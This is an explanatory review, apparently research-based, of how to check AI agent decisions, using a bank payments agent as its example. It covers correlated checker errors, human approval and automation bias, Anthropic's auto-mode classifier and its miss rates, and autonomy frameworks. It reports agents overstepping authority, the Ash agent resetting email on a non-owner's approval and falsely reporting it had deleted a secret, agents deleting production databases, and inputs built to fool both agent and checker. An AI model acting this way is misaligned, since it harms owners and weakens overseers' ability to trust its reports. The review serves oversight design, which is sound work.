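The researchers then told agents when a submission had failed and gave them one chance to repair it. This message, which gave no details of the fault, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of the mistakes they had missed after this message, and between a quarter and a half when it included the name of the failing test. An outside check can therefore keep bad work out of use more reliably than it can get the agent to fix it. Some repairs also broke tests that had previously passed, and the share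 of chains where this happened rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

### When a second model does the checking

The bank could instead have a second model review each decision. Suppose again that 100 of the agent's 10,000 decisions are wrong, and that the second model misses 10% of the errors staff plant to test it. If it also misses 10% of the agent's errors, 10 wrong decisions will get through.

However, the two models may have learned from similar data and may make mistakes on the same cases. If the checker misses 60% of the agent's own errors, 60 wrong decisions will get through, six times as many as the staff expected from their test.

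*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes measuring this problem with the coincident-failure ratio *ρ*, which is the checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors divided by its miss rate on independently planted errors. At the bank, *ρ* is 60% ÷ 10% = 6. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means that the agent and its checker tend to fail together. A ratio below 1 means that the checker catches this agent's errors more often than planted ones.

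The mathematics comes from earlier work on software reliability. For a case *x*, let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the agent makes an error, and *t*(*x*) the probability that the checker misses that error. The share of all decisions that are wrong and get through is

E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*),

where E is the average over cases and Cov, the covariance, is positive if the cases that are hard for the agent also tend to be hard for the checker. If the planted errors are representative, the first term at the bank is 0.01 × 0.10, or 10 decisions in 10,000. The covariance accounts for the other 50.

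Ghanem argues that independence must be measured even when two systems come from unrelated companies, because those companies can license the same model or train on the same public data. The article provides a way to measure independence but reports no experiment, so it gives no measured values of *ρ*.

A high ratio can also occur because the staff's planted errors were easier to spot than the agent's real ones. The bank loses the same money either way, but what it should do next depends on the cause. If a third model catches most of the errors that the checker missed, the bank should replace the checker. If the third model misses them too, the errors may be hard for any model, and the bank needs better information or a different kind of check.

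### How often models fail together

Researchers have studied shared failures since before language models existed. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a program to the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents. They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the programs contained the same mistake, calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

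Taking a majority vote among the programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues combined them in groups of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of such voting across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the reliability gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. The figure was 24% when all five came from the same model.

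Models also share errors when they answer questions or judge text:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%.
- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine model judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes.
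- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Better models might therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain.

Choosing a checker from another developer is an obvious remedy, but it may achieve less than the bank expects. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that two models accept the same false claim at the rate

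*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims and *r* is the correlation between their errors. They tested 15 open-weight models, using classifiers that read the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, it rose slightly.

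The formula helps explain this. If two models each accept 10% of false claims, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers their shared error rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving one model's error rate lowers the shared error rate to 2.9%. So the bank should not accept a much less accurate checker just because it comes from a different company.

Direct tests of code and document review gave similar results. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 code modules, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors. One review by the model that wrote the material, in a fresh session, and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the advantage may have come from the outside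 model's ability rather than from using two different models. The origin of some of the same-model records is also uncertain.

A reviewer that can edit work may make it worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's failed programs and broke 5 that had worked. With the roles reversed, GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's failed programs and broke 13 working ones. The bank could let its checker hold a payment and explain why, but not rewrite the agent's decision.

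### What each kind of checker can establish

Formal proofs provide the strongest assurance, followed by deterministic tests, which give the same verdict every time on the same input. Review by a different model ranks third, and review by the same model ranks last. This ranking is based on how much confidence each verdict deserves, not on how many problems each checker can consider.

| Checker | What it can establish | What it cannot establish | Example at the bank |
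|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A stated property holds in every case the proof covers, if its assumptions are true | Whether the property is the right one | The software can never release more than 10,000 euros without approval |
| Deterministic test | A result meets a fixed rule in the cases tested | Anything the rule or the chosen cases leave out | The recipient's account matches the supplier register |
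| Different model | A decision looks wrong, even if no written rule covers it | That the decision is correct, or that the two models fail independently | An invoice does not fit the supplier's usual business |
| Same model | The decision contains a slip, or an error the model has learned to detect | Errors that come from its own missing knowledge or misreadings | The agent's stated reason contradicts its decision |

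Ghanem observes that proofs and deterministic tools are independent enough but limited in what they can check. There is no reason to expect a program that checks the payment limit to miss the same errors as a language model, but it cannot check whether an invoice is plausible. Even a perfect proof can show only that the software meets its specification, so it will still hold if the bank sets the limit too high.

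A checker model can review an invoice, but its approval is only evidence that the invoice is legitimate. Ghanem warns that inputs designed to fool one model often fool similar ones, so fraudsters who learn what text gets a payment past the agent may get it past the checker too.

The ranking assumes that the agent does not control the checker. The same model could rank higher for a task on which it has demonstrated its ability, as DeepSeekMath-V2 has for certain kinds of proof.

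People can sometimes detect an error shared by two models without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model to judge a claim and its opposite separately. If both models accept "this account belongs to the supplier" and "this account does not belong to the supplier", each must be wrong about one of them. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

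### What would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would use errors an agent had actually made and that outside evidence, such as confirmed fraud reports, later identified. Researchers would add planted errors of similar difficulty and some correct decisions. They would give the whole set to the same model in a fresh session and to a different model of similar accuracy, and calculate *ρ* for each type of error.

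Ghanem predicts that *ρ* will exceed 1 when the agent and checker share a model or much of their training, and says that ratios indistinguishable from 1 would refute this. That result alone would not justify self-checking, because a checker that misses 80% of all errors also has a ratio of 1. A model checking its own decisions would also need to miss few of its own errors and approve most correct decisions. If it met all three conditions, the bank would have good reason to rely on self-review for that type of error. If its ratio was high while the other model's was close to 1, the objection about shared blind spots would be right. If both ratios were high, changing models would not solve the problem.

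A few dozen errors of each kind would usually be enough to distinguish a 10% miss rate from a 60% one, but distinguishing 10% from 12% would take about 3,800 of each, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% statistical power. An agent that gets one decision in 100 wrong would have to make about 380,000 decisions to produce that many errors of its own. Any update to either model could also change the result.

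## Whether human approval is a real check

The bank could have its employee approve each release instead of using a second model. Her approval appears to be external validation because the agent cannot dictate her verdict. Some laws also require human oversight. But this check can fail if the agent doesn't ask her about the payment that needed checking, or if she would approve any payment it asked about.

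A bank employee's approval is informative only if she is less likely to approve a bad payment than a good one. Suppose the agent asks her about 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. If she approves them all, the bank learns nothing from her approval. If she rejects 80 of the fraudulent ones and almost none of the others, a payment she approves is about one-fifth as likely to be fraudulent as an unreviewed one. Feng and colleagues would call her an approver in both cases.

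### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sources of data. One is sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API, which other companies use to run Claude in their own software. Claude classified the records because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

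Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that as users gained experience, they moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, although experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Under either explanation, an interruption is not external validation of the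 actions the agent has already taken.

On the API, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls. Human involvement was less common in complex work (67%) than in the simplest tasks (87%). Actions that appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, made up 0.8% of calls.

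These figures come from one company's products, and nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering, where people can test the results. The longest turns show what the most ambitious users do, and ordinary use changed little. Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats these estimates as upper bounds. The shares for human involvement and irreversible actions are separate, so they don't show whether a person approved the irreversible actions, which would number about 8,000 in the sample.

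Many users appear to avoid approvals altogether. In newer figures from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

### Whether agents ask at the right moment

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It usually stopped to get help with the work. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of stops and sought approval or confirmation before acting in 11%. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not have been stopping at the right moments.

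Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested the timing directly in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. In each of 300 programming and database tasks, they removed or obscured three to five pieces of information the agent needed. One task asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Most of these gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions aimed at one of the gaps.

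Four leading models from early 2026 solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts when given all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. The drop is steep partly because missing a single gap was enough to fail a task. An agent with an independent 60% chance of noticing each gap would notice all four gaps in a task only 13% of the time. Still, the best model resolved only 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, and none resolved more than half in the programming tasks. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and it improved at both kinds of task, so developers can teach this skill.

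An agent can also ask the wrong person for approval. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week exercise in which twenty AI researchers tried to break agents that had email accounts, chat, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup. The researcher agreed, and agreed again when Ash double-checked.

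But the researcher was not Ash's owner and had no authority to approve the reset. The owner had to reinstall the email software. Ash reported that it had deleted the secret, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

Other agents in the exercise acted without asking anyone. Some turned brief requests into background processes with no end condition, then reported success. Shapira and colleagues place the agents at L2 on Mirsky's scale, which runs from L0 to L5, because they could carry out subtasks but could not reliably recognise when to hand over to a person, as L3 requires. Yet the same agents often requested detailed instructions when their owners wanted them to act alone. The researchers were looking for vulnerabilities in early, buggy software, so the cases show that these failures happen, but not how often.

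Users report more problems with agents that ask too little than with agents that ask too much. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies 276 user-reported failures (4.2%) as agents taking consequential or hard-to-reverse actions without permission, and 81 (1.2%) as agents asking unnecessarily. The real difference may be smaller, since people are more likely to report a lost file than a needless question.

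How often an agent should ask depends on the stakes. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) weighs the cost of a wrong action, *c*ₑ, against the labour cost of consulting a person, *c*ₗ. If the agent's probability of being wrong is *p*, it should ask when

*p* × *c*ₑ > *c*ₗ.

If a payment is 4,800 euros and a review costs 6 euros, the agent should ask for a review whenever the chance of a wrong release exceeds one in 800. An overconfident agent will underestimate that chance and release payments it should have asked about.

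This calculation assumes that the employee always answers correctly. If she catches a fraction *q* of the errors, asking her is worthwhile only when *q* × *p* × *c*ₑ exceeds *c*ₗ. If she catches one error in eight, the agent should ask only when the chance of a wrong release is above one in 100. The bank therefore needs to know what fraction of errors she catches before it can decide when its agent should ask.

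### How much an approval reveals

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, only 13.6% of testers rejected a clearly dangerous command in a permission prompt. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with the dangerous command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

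The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was promoting an automated alternative. But its usage data are consistent with the result. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and reject 39% of the plans it presents. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more when they have a proposal to consider, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

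People do much better when they expect threats. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. About a third of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them. Some players caught threats by blocking almost everything. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one safe command in five.

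How well approval works also depends on what the reviewer can see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. A user who approves `python3 setup.py`, for instance, authorises whatever code the file contains. In a case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked an agent to run a deployment tool that also overwrote the project's source code. The command matched the request exactly, but a short report from a trial run in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, showed the damage.

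When a person relies on the agent's own summary, the agent controls much of the evidence for its request. The bank should show its employee the payment records as well as the agent's explanation, and limit how often it asks for her approval. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention.

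### Automation bias

Even an attentive reviewer may defer to the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

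Expertise reduces this bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the AI's suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below what participants had achieved without advice.

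Experiments may overstate automation bias in ordinary work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed studies of explainable AI and found that nine reported automation bias and four did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that matched their jobs. Many of the other nine recruited online workers who knew little about the task and had no stake in it. The bank should therefore test its own fraud staff before assuming that they would do as badly as the online workers, or that their training protects them.

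### A classifier that approves on the user's behalf

Anthropic responded to careless approvals by automating many of them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users were accepting 93% of approval prompts, and that users who tired of the prompts could turn off every check. Anthropic had also recorded cases where its agents took more initiative than users wanted, including deleting remote code branches and attempting changes to a production database.

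In auto mode, Claude Code makes three kinds of decision:

- It allows actions on a fixed list of safe tools, such as reading files, and anything the user's own narrow rules permit.
- It allows edits to files inside the project, which people can review and reverse later.
- It sends everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to a classifier built on a Claude model.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the result is "block", it re-evaluates the action with step-by-step reasoning. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get an action approved. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and prompts the user.

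In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday work but the least certain, since with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history.

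In the August experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but notes that 11% of the commands would still have got through. He also wants more independent evidence for Anthropic's security claims.

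An outside test of a different kind of mistake gave much worse results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents routine jobs, such as deleting old files, and compared each action with a list of permitted targets. The automatic approvers allowed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. The Claude Code figure is based on only 24 actions.

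The approvers missed out-of-scope actions mainly because they lacked information. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the action broke appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' outputs. For example, an agent might delete a colleague's files because the user had not said to delete only the user's own. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules and reran the approvers on the same actions, the miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The approvers also blocked fewer permitted actions.

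Anthropic's testers faced plainly dangerous commands, whereas many of these actions were wrong only because of a limit nobody had written down. A person may know such a limit, which is a good reason to keep asking people about unclear cases and to write down the limits for everything else.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that human review can work where errors are grave comes from breast screening in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every scan. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the alternative:

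1. An AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score.
2. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists knew the score but first read the scan without any marks from the AI. For scores of 8 to 10, they then looked again with suspicious areas marked.
4. The radiologists decided whom to recall for further tests. They had instructions to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the AI's finding was obviously false.

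A radiologist read every scan, and the AI never cleared a woman by itself. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone.

The table combines the final results, detection rates from the expert panel paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and workload figures from the interim analysis of about 80,000 women.

| Outcome | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
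|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Scan readings in the interim analysis | 46,345 | 83,231 |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one, or within two years. With AI support, workload fell by 44% and the interval cancer rate was 12% lower, though chance could explain the difference in cancer rates. The plausible range for that difference was from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, which rules out the 20% increase that the researchers had set in advance as their limit.

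The interim figures suggest that the radiologists did more than endorse the AI's score. About 4,000 of the 39,996 women in the AI-supported group would have had a score of 10, the highest risk rating, but radiologists recalled only 861 women in total, so they must have cleared at least three-quarters of the scans with that score. Of the women they recalled, 28% had cancer. Even if every detected cancer had been in a scan that scored 10, only about 6% of those scans would have contained one.

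Cancer was also rare in this trial, so rarity alone cannot explain why Anthropic's testers missed dangerous commands. The 16 radiologists were trained specialists, 12 of whom read at least 5,000 cases a year. They examined the original images, and reading scans was their job rather than an interruption to it.

The trial does not show how the AI would have performed without radiologists, because every group had them. It also took place at a single reading centre with one AI product. For the bank, it supports using a risk score to decide whether one or two people review a payment, but not releasing low-risk payments without review.

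### Testing approval at the bank

The evidence lacks a trial in which experts review a real agent's proposals in their own work. The bank could run one by randomly assigning held payments to three kinds of review. In one group, the employee would see the agent's recommendation first. In another, she would study the payment records and write down her own view before seeing the recommendation. In a third, a classifier would decide. Staff would add fraudulent test payments at a realistic rate, blocked so that no money could leave, and later fraud reports would reveal errors on the real payments. The trial should last for months and vary the number of requests per day, because reviewers' attention may fade.

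The employee's approval would be a real check if she rejected most bad payments and few good ones. If she approved both at the same rate, her approval would record who was accountable but wouldn't make the payments safer. If she did well with 20 requests a day and badly with 200, the bank would need to limit how many it sent her. A classifier that caught the same errors could take over the routine cases.

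The employee could judge every payment she saw correctly while the agent released the fraudulent ones without asking her. To test whether the agent asks when it should, the bank would also need experts to review a random sample of the payments the agent released on its own. If one in 1,000 of those should have been referred to her, a sample of 3,000 would contain only about three, so the audit would have to be large or focus on riskier payments.

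## Which decisions may go unchecked where errors are grave

If the bank's employee reviews only some of the held payments, the agent decides the rest unchecked. Nobody needs to approve a repeated database lookup, but releasing a fraudulent payment can cost a customer their savings. The bank therefore has to work out which decisions it can safely leave to the agent.

Some researchers and companies hold that no agent should act wholly outside human control, whatever the task. Others would limit each action according to how much harm it can do and whether anyone can undo it. Critics of both approaches point out that harm can build up over several permitted actions, or begin earlier, when an agent chooses which options to show a person.

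### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They state who is in control at each level of their five-level scale. With a router, people decide how each function works and the system decides only when to run it. With a multi-step agent, people decide which functions exist, and the system chooses which to use, when and how. At the top level, where the model writes and runs new code, they list only the system as in control.

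They collected claims about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news reports, and sorted them under 14 values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. For each value they asked what happens as people hand over more control. For some values, such as efficiency, they found that both the benefits and the risks grew. The risks to privacy, safety and security also grew.

Their security argument is the most specific. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can reach, so they can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes its own code can cause a security breach that no developer foresaw, or create a process that bypasses a guardrail. They also warn that operations that are safe individually can be harmful in combination, and that people are more likely to misplace their trust in a system that is usually right.

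Mitchell and colleagues support the argument with a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The case shows the value of human judgement, but also of a second source of information, since people could not have corrected the first system without another to compare it with.

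Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could help scientists understand human intelligence and offset human error, and that fully autonomous artificial general intelligence could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence, and that they found no clear benefit in giving up all control.

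This argument is qualitative and does not compare accident rates between levels. It is most persuasive where one mistake could be catastrophic, but it draws the line in an awkward place for everyday use. Coding agents now routinely write and run code, which would put them all at the top level. Mitchell and colleagues limit their ban to agents that do this beyond predefined constraints, so it may not cover an agent confined to a sandbox. It also does not cover a payments agent with a fixed set of tools, which is one level lower, although they warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. A ban on full autonomy therefore leaves most of the bank's question unanswered.

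### Failing a task to keep a rule

Microsoft has proposed a related principle for its own models. In September 2026 it published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for public consultation. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

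THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the draft code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the code, a model must accept shutdown, and it must fail a task rather than work around a rule.

Suppose the payments agent has to clear its queue by five o'clock, but the database that confirms who owns an account is down. Under Microsoft's principle, the agent would leave the payments on hold and report that it had not finished. Some suppliers would get their money late, which is a minor harm compared with fraud.

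Failing is less safe when the task itself prevents harm. If an agent's job is to stop fraudulent payments and it gives up, the payments may go through by default. The bank would have to decide what happens after a failure. It could, for example, hold every payment until staff return.

The principle also works only if models obey it. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training, so there is no evidence of how well its models would comply. Agents in the AuthorizationBench tests sometimes overstepped their authority, so a bank should also enforce its most important rules in software.

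### Decisions too fast or too many to review

The obvious objection to keeping people in control is that they are too slow. Card companies' fraud tools, for example, work far faster than any person. Ghanem gives similar cases from computer security, such as slowing a burst of login attempts that use stolen passwords, or isolating a computer that is leaking data. The harm would occur before anyone approved the action.

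Machines can also be good at such work. The US defence research agency DARPA prohibited human interaction in the final of its 2025 AI Cyber Challenge. Ghanem reports that the competing systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. The average cost was about $152 per task.

Ghanem responds by moving the human decision earlier. An accountable person defines an "action envelope", which sets out the kinds of action the machine may take immediately and the limits on each. Every action inside the envelope must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate, and people audit these actions afterwards. Actions outside the envelope wait for approval, and if they cannot wait, the machine may not take them. For example, a card company could let its software freeze a card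 for an hour but not close the customer's account.

The objection is still partly right, because decisions inside the envelope go unchecked and people keep control only over the limits. Mitchell and colleagues could accept this arrangement, since they favour semi-autonomous systems with clear boundaries and reliable ways to override them.

Ghanem also predicts that when there are too many decisions to review properly, auditing a sample will catch more errors than approving every action. Suppose the employee receives 2,000 payments a day, of which 20 are fraudulent. If she rushes through them all and catches 5% of the frauds, she finds one. If she examines a random 200 carefully and catches 80% of the frauds among them, she finds 1.6 on average. The 5% is about the rate at which Anthropic's testers rejected a dangerous command late in a session.

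The sample does better, but more than 18 fraudulent payments still get past her, and it helps only if she finishes before the hourly batch leaves. Most of the protection would have to come from the envelope's limits on payment size and recipients. Nobody has yet tested the prediction directly, and Ghanem says it would be wrong if per-action approval kept its catch rate as volume rose.

### Five properties of an action

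To decide what belongs in an envelope, Ghanem assesses each action by five criteria:

- **Consequence:** how severe the harm is if the action is wrong.
- **Reversibility:** whether anyone can undo the action, and how quickly.
- **Time-criticality:** how long the decision can wait, compared with the time a competent person needs to review it.
- **Verifiability:** whether a check independent of the agent exists for the property that matters. Deterministic tests and formal proofs score highest. A checker model counts only if its coincident-failure ratio with the agent, *ρ*, is acceptably close to 1.
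- **Adversarial exposure:** whether an attacker can influence the information the agent relies on, or whether the action changes the system's own models, detection thresholds or checks.

Ghanem considers reversibility the most important because it limits the damage from an error. In a 2025 incident, an agent on a coding platform deleted a live production database during a declared code freeze, but people could restore it from the platform's snapshot. PocketOS had no recent backup when an agent deleted its database, so that deletion was harder to undo.

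The criteria determine the highest level of autonomy an action may have. At L0, which is below the levels in the table, a person performs the action.

| Highest level | Who does what | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| L4, full autonomy | The machine acts, and people learn of it afterwards or not at all | Undo is automatic and fast, consequence is low, verifiability is high and exposure is low |
| L3, bounded autonomy | The machine acts within an envelope, while a person can veto or halt it and audits a sample | There is no time for review and the action is reversible or verifiable, or the action misses only one L4 condition |
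| L2, approved autonomy | A person approves each action, having formed a view before seeing the machine's recommendation | Consequence is high or the action is hard to undo, and there is time for informed review |
| L1, advisory | The machine proposes, and a person decides and acts | Verifiability is low, and either consequence or exposure is high |
| Governance | People always decide | The decision changes a specification or an envelope, accepts remaining risk, retrains or replaces a model, disables a control, or signs off an incident |

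One agent can therefore have different levels for different actions. A security agent may attack an isolated copy of a system at L3, but it may attack the live system only at L2, with approval. It may isolate a production computer at L3 if someone has tested that the computer can be restored automatically, and otherwise only at L2.

The conditions sometimes overlap. A 20-euro payment that nobody can recall, made to a trusted supplier, may miss only one L4 condition, which would allow L3. But it is also hard to undo and can wait for review, which points to L2. Ghanem does not specify which condition takes priority, so a cautious bank would choose the lower level. The accountable owner also decides what counts as "high" or "low", so two banks could reach different results for the same payment. The scheme is a reasoned proposal, and no experiment has yet shown that organisations using it have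 fewer serious errors.

### The payments agent's four powers

Ghanem designed the scheme for software security, but its criteria also suit payments. The table assumes that small payments wait for the hourly batch and that staff can cancel them while they wait.

| Power | Consequence | Reversible? | Time to review? | Independent check? | Exposure | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry a failed lookup | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low | L4 |
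| Release a small payment | Low | Until the batch leaves | Yes | Weak | High | L1 |
| Move the risk threshold | High | The setting is, but payments already sent may not be | Yes | Partial | High | Governance |
| Rewrite the screening rule | High | The code is, but payments already sent may not be | Yes | Partial | High | Governance |

A retry only reads data, so the bank can leave it to the agent as long as a program limits the number of attempts.

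The agent may only advise on small payments, because verifiability is low and exposure is high. No independent check establishes that a payment is honest, and fraudsters can write whatever they like on an invoice. Limiting it to advice is stricter than the bank's current arrangement, in which the agent releases up to 10,000 euros by itself.

The bank could raise that level without a better model. Suppose it limits the agent to recipients it has paid before without complaint, and a separate program confirms that their account details have not changed. Verifiability is now high, and only exposure to fraudsters still rules out L4, so the agent may release those payments at L3. The 4,800-euro payment to a new supplier would still go to the employee. A criminal who had taken over an old supplier's account would pass the check, so the bank would still need a limit on the total amount.

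The risk threshold is different because it determines which payments the agent may release. Raising it from 40 to 50 widens the agent's envelope, and Ghanem leaves every such change to people. The agent can propose a figure, but the accountable owner decides. Rewriting the screening rule is most like updating a detection model, for which Ghanem requires the owner's sign-off, an independent party's evaluation on held-back data, and then approval of the change itself.

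### Singapore's framework

Singapore has adopted a similar approach in official guidance. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the framework on 22 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts: assessing and limiting risks at the start, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling users to act responsibly.

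The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises organisations in its framework that an agent's risk depends on factors such as the scope of its actions, their reversibility and the agent's level of autonomy. Ghanem treats autonomy as the result of an assessment, while IMDA also treats it as a source of risk. The two views are compatible if an organisation chooses a provisional level of autonomy, assesses the risk at that level, and lowers the level when the risk is too high, as in ExxonMobil's flowchart.

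IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the new version drew on industry feedback and added case studies, as well as advice on multi-agent systems, agents bought from third parties, and automation bias.

In one case study, an agent at the Singapore company Dayos handles every internal IT request, either resolving it or sending it to a person. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, Dayos assesses every type of request for severity of impact, reversibility and feasibility of human oversight, and uses the resulting risk tiers to limit what the agent does.

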